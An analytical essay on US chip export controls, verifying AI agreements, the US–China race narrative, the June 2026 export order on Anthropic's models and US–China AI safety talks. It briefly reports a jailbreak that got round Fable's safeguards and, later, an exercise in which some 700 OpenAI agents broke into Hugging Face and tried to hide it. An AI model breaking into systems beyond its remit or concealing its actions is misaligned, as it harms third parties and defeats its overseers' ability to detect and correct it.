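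Cheaper monitoring could make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if the countries verify that they are doing matching safety research, and for 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These durations depend on the values Gan assumed, but the model gives a reason to develop cheap checks before anyone needs them.

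Supporters also argue that tools aimed at China are easier to get through Congress. The House committee's vote for the Chip Security Act was unanimous, and no proposal to limit American AI companies has had that kind of support in Congress. Supporters conclude that safety advocates should build the tools that Congress is willing to back.

The politicians voted to stop China from getting chips, but an agreement would also require American companies to declare their own chips and let foreign inspectors check them. Nothing in the Chip Security Act suggests that its supporters would accept this. Under one of Avellar and Grunewald's methods, for example, BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random, and the owner would have to send that chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours to show that it was still in the country. This could work well in Malaysia, but a reciprocal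 agreement would also require a company in Virginia to send its chips to the Chinese embassy in Washington.

### Why China distrusts the tools

China has already objected to tracking technology in American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 and provide supporting documents, about two weeks after the US government had agreed to let sales of the chip resume. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its notice gave no technical evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down remotely.

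Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published the post that called such features a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip encrypted users' messages but was designed to let officials unlock them. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it.

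The regulator did not name the American experts, but the claims it attributed to them resemble the case that Aarne, Fist and Withers made for operating licences. Aarne, Fist and Withers were writing about future chips, however, and had not claimed that Nvidia could already switch chips off. A real drawback of the research is that a proposal its supporters see as a basis for cooperation can look in Beijing like a plan to disable Chinese data centres. American politicians who present it as a way to beat China make that reading more likely.

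Beijing may also have had commercial motives. It was already steering companies away from the H20 that summer, and a security accusation was a convenient way to push customers towards Huawei. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials believed the H20 had a back door. It is much better evidence of how they would respond if Washington asked them to accept American monitoring hardware, since they could raise the same objection whether or not they believed it.

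Nvidia's later location software makes a promise about future chips harder to believe. So does Foster's planned bill on operating licences, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared. But the software doesn't show that the accusation was right, since Nvidia announced the software openly and built it first for a newer generation of chips.

Some researchers on AI agreements have moved away from monitoring built into the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among its main problems, especially for checks between the United States and China. They also warn that American AI chips have security flaws that the maker often can't fix after production, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. As an alternative, they describe separate devices that both governments would design together, inspect and take apart at random. *Verifying Restrictions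 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could also use verification tools for harmful purposes and that research on these tools could help people evade the rules, but concludes that the benefits are greater.

Work on export enforcement does little to produce the jointly designed devices, because BIS doesn't need equipment that China trusts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and counters that record a chip's total computation. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the full set of mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in place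 between 2032 and 2034. By then many more of China's chips may be its own, and methods that depend on Nvidia or TSMC would not cover them.

Inspections could fill some of the gap sooner. Scher and Thiergart think that governments willing to let inspectors into each other's data centres could do without much of the missing technology, at least for counting chips. This makes the lack of trust between governments a bigger obstacle than the lack of technology. With enough trust to exchange inspectors, two governments could start with clipboards and cameras, and American chip tracking would be useful but not essential.

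### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

American officials have used export law to restrict an American laboratory's models only once, and the restriction lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that share the same underlying technology, though Fable has extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied both inside and outside the United States, and included the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)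 reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards and use abilities that the company had blocked. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws. It said that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check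 it.

About two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. As conditions of the approval, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, work with the government on security for future models, and report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to bring the controls back. An unnamed source told The AZB that Anthropic had also added a safeguard against jailbreaks.

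For a few weeks, the government ran something like a licensing system for a frontier model without a new law. Muehlhauser's 2023 list had included controls on exporting the most capable models to any country. People who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release could find the speed of the order encouraging. Anthropic, which counts itself among the safety advocates, supported the power but not the way officials used it. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that companies could hardly release new models if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

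Other critics objected to officials choosing who gets access. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, Gold reports. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

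Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal, and the order stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from everyone else. A company that had already checked its users' passports could have kept selling to Americans. The order's terms also shut out foreigners who make models safer, including British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. An international agreement would need more of this kind of access for foreign testers.

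The order also didn't address the systems that a company uses internally, where Sastry and colleagues thought the danger of losing control might be greater. It restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic's American employees could still use Mythos inside the company, and by Anthropic's description, the order didn't stop them from training Mythos's successor.

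## Whether the research fed a US–China race

The most serious charge against the donors is that people they funded helped persuade US officials that the country was racing China to build AGI. Officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to hurry, which could have made AI less safe even if the export controls worked as intended.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, is one of the main academic critics of the race story. One of his co-authors set out the criticism in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. According to the article, three ideas spread among American policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI might be near, it might arrive suddenly, and the first country to get it might gain lasting dominance. Washington already saw China as a rival in AI, and these ideas made reaching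 AGI first the goal of that rivalry.

The case for racing requires that AGI arrive soon, arrive suddenly, and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. If AGI is decades away, nobody has to hurry now. If it arrives gradually, a country that falls behind has time to notice and catch up. If the advantage doesn't last, coming second is bearable.

According to Transformer, CSET, RAND, Eric Schmidt and his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, were among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, available as a draft dated 28 April 2026. Rendall and colleagues still listed it as unpublished that October.

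Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The donor therefore paid for a critique of its own grantees' influence, which makes the critique hard to dismiss as an outside attack. But the article devotes far more words to technology companies than to the donor, and a publication with other funders might have given the donor more attention.

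### Who told the race story, and when

The story of an AI race with China is older than CSET. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence contractors, officials and technology companies soon began to cite China to justify what they wanted. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, named that industry and the US defence establishment as the story's loudest promoters. In 2025 He and Heeks reviewed writing on an "AI cold war" and traced the idea largely to officials and policy pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security.

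| Year | Who | What they said | About AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, in a sponsored magazine article | The contest matters as much as the space race, or more | No |
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Yes |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead | No |
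| 2019 | Mark Esper, defence secretary | Technology companies should help the military with AI because of China's ambitions | No |
| 2023 | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist | The greatest risk of AI is that China uses it to win global dominance | No |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | The free world's survival depends on winning | Yes |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Allied democracies should develop AI fast and keep chips from rivals | Yes |
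| November 2024 | US–China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress should fund a project like the Manhattan Project to get AGI | Yes |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | No |

Most of the early versions were about defence contracts, market share or regulation. Wang, whose company Scale sells AI services to the military, also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. Neither company's argument depended on AGI. Transformer reports that in those years Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

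OpenAI was the first to tell the AGI version of the race story. Two years before CSET opened, Altman asked the intelligence officials for billions of dollars in government funding so that OpenAI could keep up with the Chinese project he described. One official later concluded that his claim about the project was "just being used as a sales pitch". Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who made the AGI version famous in 2024, had both worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, though nothing suggests that the grant paid for Altman's pitch.

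Each of these people also stood to gain from the story. Aschenbrenner's essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan-style project gave very little evidence for it. Its almost 800-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supported that claim. Helberg advises Karp and is now an under secretary of state.

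Critics compare the claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and American politicians demanded a build-up, but later intelligence showed it had four. The comparison fits claims about China's intentions, which outsiders can't easily check, better than claims about Chinese models, most of which anyone can test.

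Safety researchers contributed less to the general story of rivalry than to the three ideas that linked it to AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute discussed how the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jason Matheny had researched threats to humanity's survival at the same institute, where Flynn had also worked. People from the donors' circle therefore knew these ideas years before Washington took them up.

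*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), published a year before CSET opened, warned of the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

### What CSET and RAND published

CSET's papers on chips did not rest on the three ideas. Its reassuring research on Chinese spending found rough parity with the United States. That finding also did not support what Wang told Congress, though he may have been using a different measure.

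Helen Toner of CSET also doubts that a winner would keep its advantage. Rendall and colleagues list her among those who think spies could soon steal whatever the winner had gained.

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente strategy" that he credited to a RAND draft. A group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and keep the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became democracies, or else face allied militaries with better AI. Matheny was running RAND by then, and it had received tens of millions of dollars from the same donors. No public record shows whether their money paid for the draft, but this is the clearest documented case of a safety-funded think tank supplying a plan for winning the race.

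RAND has also published arguments on the other side. Rendall and colleagues use a 2025 collection of essays, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*. Its editors took the race for granted in the title, but the contributors did not agree that anyone should race. Sarah Kreps writes about how faster AGI development could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage's essay is called "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster". James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, since that power could take countermeasures.

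CSET alumni in the White House could have passed the ideas on in conversation, so published papers may not show their influence. Accounts differ on when officials' concern about AGI grew. Transformer reports that key officials became increasingly concerned after ChatGPT appeared, which was after the October 2022 controls. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI in general, then came to worry that China would reach AGI first, which led to the controls. Triolo's version fits what Chhabra and some of the former officials in WIRED's account recall of 2022.

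If Triolo is right, a few safety-funded researchers probably did help bring AGI into chip policy. But the three ideas don't by themselves lead to racing. Rendall and colleagues take all three seriously and still conclude that the United States should avoid a race, because they add a fourth: nobody may be able to control the system the winner builds. A country that believes this would see little to gain from winning. The officials in WIRED's account seem to have adopted the parts of the safety movement's thinking that favour speed but not those that favour caution.

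Aschenbrenner included the fourth idea and still wanted to race. He thought that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead for safety work and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. In response to his fear that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, they point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

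### The same story with looser controls

The second Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but loosened the chip controls. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and AI models.

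Amodei and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed publicly in September 2025 about selling the chips to China. Amodei said that selling them was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Su agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity to spread AI systems built on American technology.

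The idea of a race with China could support either selling chips to China or withholding them, depending on what the race was for. If the aim is to build AGI first, each chip sold helps a rival, but selling chips makes sense in a race for market share because it keeps customers away from Huawei. The safety researchers' ideas mattered because they supported withholding chips. Without them, Washington would probably still have talked about a race, but it would have had a weaker reason to ban chip sales to a whole country.

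The first Trump administration restricted Huawei and SMIC without any theory about AGI, so such restrictions can arise without arguments about an AGI race. Rendall and colleagues conclude from the later loosening of restrictions that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

By October 2026 the administration was calling AI "super intelligence" and had created a Super Intelligence Force to advise on it, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. VOA describes the phrase as the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so its use is weak evidence that officials expect machines far more capable than people. The force's task is to recommend a response to AI that doesn't weaken American leadership in the technology race.

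### Whether China is racing for AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2026 that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. On their account, the race to AGI is among American companies.

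Chinese plans mostly support them. The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry by 2030. Transformer reports that the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to a *Foreign Policy* article relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. It is unclear what counts as adoption.

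China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions "general artificial intelligence", but only to say that the country will explore ways of developing it. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it does not necessarily refer to a system that outperforms people at everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

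Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers are competing "along other axes of progress", which he lists as efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models lead to AGI at all. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

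Evidence on the other side grew in 2026. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that by November Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

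Government language has also shifted a little. Guidelines that the party and cabinet issued on 9 October 2026 call for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power, and use of the "new nationwide system", a form of state-led mobilisation, to speed up important products. President Xi has compared such efforts with the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But the same guidelines promote AI Plus, warn against "blind investment" and threaten to punish officials who cause large losses, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A government starting a crash programme would probably not tell officials to spend cautiously.

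Chinese state media have also carried warnings about superintelligence. In February 2026 China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on this risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion might become more cautious, or it might decide that it must not come second.

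The public evidence fits a Chinese government that wants AI used throughout its economy, and Chinese companies that try to keep up with the American frontier for commercial reasons. Public documents can't rule out a secret decision by Beijing to race for AGI, and people who suspect one argue that a country may gamble when it sees its chances shrinking. But an AGI programme would need a very large concentration of chips, and Beijing spent much of 2026 keeping American chips out. American AI companies are in a race with Chinese ones, even if the two governments are not in a race for AGI.

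Defenders of the chip controls can claim some of the credit for China's modest AGI efforts. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital for it to make sense to put everything into scaling. If she is right, critics who cite those modest efforts are partly citing an effect of the controls they oppose. The controls can only be part of the explanation, because Beijing has treated AI as a tool for economic growth since at least 2017, when its companies could buy any chip they could afford.

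### The quarrel inside the safety movement

Some effective altruists call the export controls a declaration of hostility and think they are enough to start an arms race. They argue that controls force the two economies apart, and that countries that no longer depend on each other lose less by racing and gain more by winning. They also think controls are hard to justify unless one expects a race eventually, and infer that the AI policy specialists who supported the controls found an arms race acceptable. One effective altruist recalls concluding that the movement's future AI policy work would probably do more harm than good, partly because others celebrated the controls as a great success, but more because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder financed effective altruist causes.

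Others reply that CSET generally worked against escalation, and that the controls held China back without speeding up American AI. They use "arms race" only for a contest in which each side builds up its own capability as fast as it can. Refusing to sell chips is not a Manhattan Project, and some people who supported the controls opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Muehlhauser, who had doubts about subsidies for American AI, is an example.

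The argument about separate economies is a stronger objection to the October 2022 rules than to CSET's early papers, which recommended keeping China dependent on foreign chips. But those papers also recommended denying China the machines to make its own chips, which a Chinese official would almost certainly have seen as unfriendly.

The inference about motives goes too far, since a person can support controls to limit how many organisations hold dangerous models, or because a race seems likely whatever Washington does. But the critics are right that many people in the movement talked about beating China. One participant reported that many people worried about catastrophic AI risk expressed very hawkish opinions at an AI security forum in Las Vegas.

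The defenders are roughly right that the controls themselves didn't speed up American AI, though some of the chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China will have gone to American companies. Their claim is a weaker defence of the arguments for the controls, because officials who believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate have as much reason to speed up AI at home as to slow China down. The 2024 commission and Aschenbrenner both drew that conclusion.

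Safety organisations also spread the story of a US–China race through their choice of words. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the United States and China had been competing for AI chips for years. A safety researcher objected that the competitors were mostly companies, and that Google and Microsoft cared far more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's. Another member of the movement replied that the US government plainly did care whether Google or Alibaba had more. Both were right, but saying that "the US" and "China" are competing suggests a contest between two governments, which poorly described AI development in either country at the time.

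Safety arguments can now prolong a race even when the people making them want to slow down. On a visit to Washington in 2026, Qian, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that several people wanted stricter controls so that the United States would be further ahead and more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei, in his essay on pacing AI development, wants the lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible". Without a target, the argument for getting ahead first can justify putting off a slowdown forever, and Qian expects that it will.

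Four years after the October 2022 export controls, Beijing has not concentrated its chips and money on building AGI, as it should have if the controls had started a race. It has put more effort into making its own chips and has retaliated with controls on raw materials. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage of its own, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. So far the controls have made the two governments more hostile without drawing Beijing into an AGI race, and that hostility is harmful even if the race never comes.

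## What the controls did to US–China talks on AI risk

Hostility between the two governments could harm AI safety even without a race if it stops them from dealing with dangers they share. The technology consultant Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that US policy on AI and China has already blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Some supporters of the controls think they make talks more likely, because a China short of chips has more reason to talk and Washington has something to offer in return. We can roughly test these views because Washington tightened its chip rules around some meetings and loosened them before others.

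| Date | Meeting | US chip policy at the time | Result on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Tighter since the previous month | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | No recent change | One day of talks, no agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Peru | New limits on memory chips two weeks later | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi, South Korea | One-year suspension of a new control | None announced |
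| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Looser, with H200 sales allowed | Agreement to start new talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Still loose on sales | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | New limits on rented chips three days earlier | An unwritten understanding on military AI |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the CSET alumnus who had pushed the chip controls through the White House, led the American delegation with a State Department official. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Afterwards they reported raising concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side reported objecting to American restrictions on its AI industry and called the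 exchange professional and constructive. The governments did not hold a second official round before Biden left office.

The Geneva talks are some evidence that the controls got in the way, because the controls were one of the few subjects the Chinese account named, but this doesn't show that the controls ended the talks. Beijing has suspended talks with Washington several times, usually citing Taiwan. In August 2022, two months before the October controls, it stopped climate talks and talks between military commanders after Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it stopped nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. It has mostly responded to chip controls by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The Carnegie Endowment also found that Biden's diplomacy with China foundered in his first two years and recovered in the next two, although the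 chip controls became stricter during the recovery.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a limited set of technologies. On 2 December BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

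Both sides gave up little by making the statement, since neither was known to be planning to let software launch nuclear weapons, and it included no way to verify compliance. It also didn't cover the systems inside AI companies, which worry the donors most. But it was the first such commitment the two leaders had made together, and it came while the chip dispute was getting worse.

### Complaints about chips and complaints about dominance

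Meanwhile, China was proposing its own global rules for AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS issued its second round of chip controls. The initiative opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries develop AI. A year later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the annual AI conference in Shanghai. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

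Beijing therefore treats access to technology as part of AI governance, whereas American officials in Geneva kept the two separate. This makes a broad agreement harder, because a treaty on China's terms would probably have to address chip exports, which Washington regards as a matter of its own national security.

Li made two complaints in his July 2025 speech. He listed the short supply of computing chips among the obstacles to AI, and Washington could fix that by selling more chips. He also warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, which was a complaint about American aims. Nvidia had announced about two weeks earlier that it could resume H20 sales to China, and three days before the speech the White House published its plan for global dominance in AI. Chinese officials kept complaining after Washington had given ground on chips, which suggests that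 selling chips while talking about dominance would not satisfy Beijing. The evidence is weak, because the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip.

On the eve of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, regretted that US–China relations were getting worse just as the science was speeding up. She said this was hurting efforts to manage the risks. Her remark is good first-hand evidence that the rivalry worried a well-connected Chinese participant in these discussions, but she didn't single out export controls, which were one of several causes of the bad relations.

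Triolo was in Paris too, at a closed-door meeting where China presented its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. He also joined a panel on how AI developers could keep working together without clear government policy. In his account, no Chinese participants at either event refused to discuss safety because of the chip controls. He thinks the international process that Britain began in 2023 made much progress over 18 months. China attended its first summit, at Bletchley Park, two weeks after the second round of controls, so that progress happened while the controls were in force.

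The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, while China signed it. Washington was still the more reluctant government in November 2026, when Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese anger over the chip controls can't explain an American refusal, though nobody knows how much Beijing would accept, because it risks little by supporting global rules while the United States refuses them.

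The clearest harm may be to safety advocates' reputation in China. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese responses to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development were dismissive, and one common view is that the party sees talk of catastrophe as Western paranoia or a way to hold China back. Amodei's proposal gave that suspicion some support by combining a slowdown among democratic countries with keeping advanced chips from China. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the warning and the chip restrictions were one policy. Some would have dismissed the warning anyway, but advocates make it easier to dismiss when they argue for both at once.

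### The incident channel and the dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who supported the talks as a way to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to disclose less.

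At the Washington summit that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen by November, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would happen in November. Both described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits neither government to act on them.

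The two leaders also wanted different things. Before the summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The incident channel is the more practical result, though the two governments still have to build it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests it might be used when an AI agent from one country breaks into websites or other systems in the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects officials to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the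 two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

Washington can tell Beijing over a hotline only what AI companies have noticed and reported. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents they were until nine days after the attack began.

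Two donor-funded groups that helped with the controls also supported this kind of contact. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that Washington and Beijing needed a habit of talking before a crisis came. The institute had received the donors' grant for chip export enforcement.

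### What happened when Washington tightened the rules again

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for a donor worried about loss of control, because either country could produce a dangerous model and better tests would help both.

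Six days later BIS announced its rule on rented chips. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for more coordination on AI safety. The Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China's foreign and commerce ministries complained about chips, while its president made the offer on safety. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a state-media report, quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who urged Washington to address the problems it had created. He Weiwen discussed the rule as a threat to economic ties, not as a reason to stop talking about AI safety. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told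 The Straits Times that the silence on chips didn't surprise him, because Beijing was focused on the general direction of relations.

Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should never take major military actions on its own. This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that neither government included it in a written statement. The American position on regulation was also unclear. According to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in the same city.

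Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but mention no separate session of the new dialogue. The scope of the incident channel was still unclear. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

Looser chip rules may have helped the talks restart in 2026, since Trump had allowed H200 sales five months before the Beijing summit. But tighter rules in November did not stop Xi from repeating his offer three days later. A trade truce, two leaders who wanted to get along, and new worries about AI cyberattacks may all have mattered more than chips. After the summit, a Fudan University (2026) assessment called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The 2026 meetings are good evidence that modest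 talks can survive a chip dispute, but weak evidence about harder steps, such as letting the other side test one's models, because neither government has tried them.

### Whether the controls bought anything

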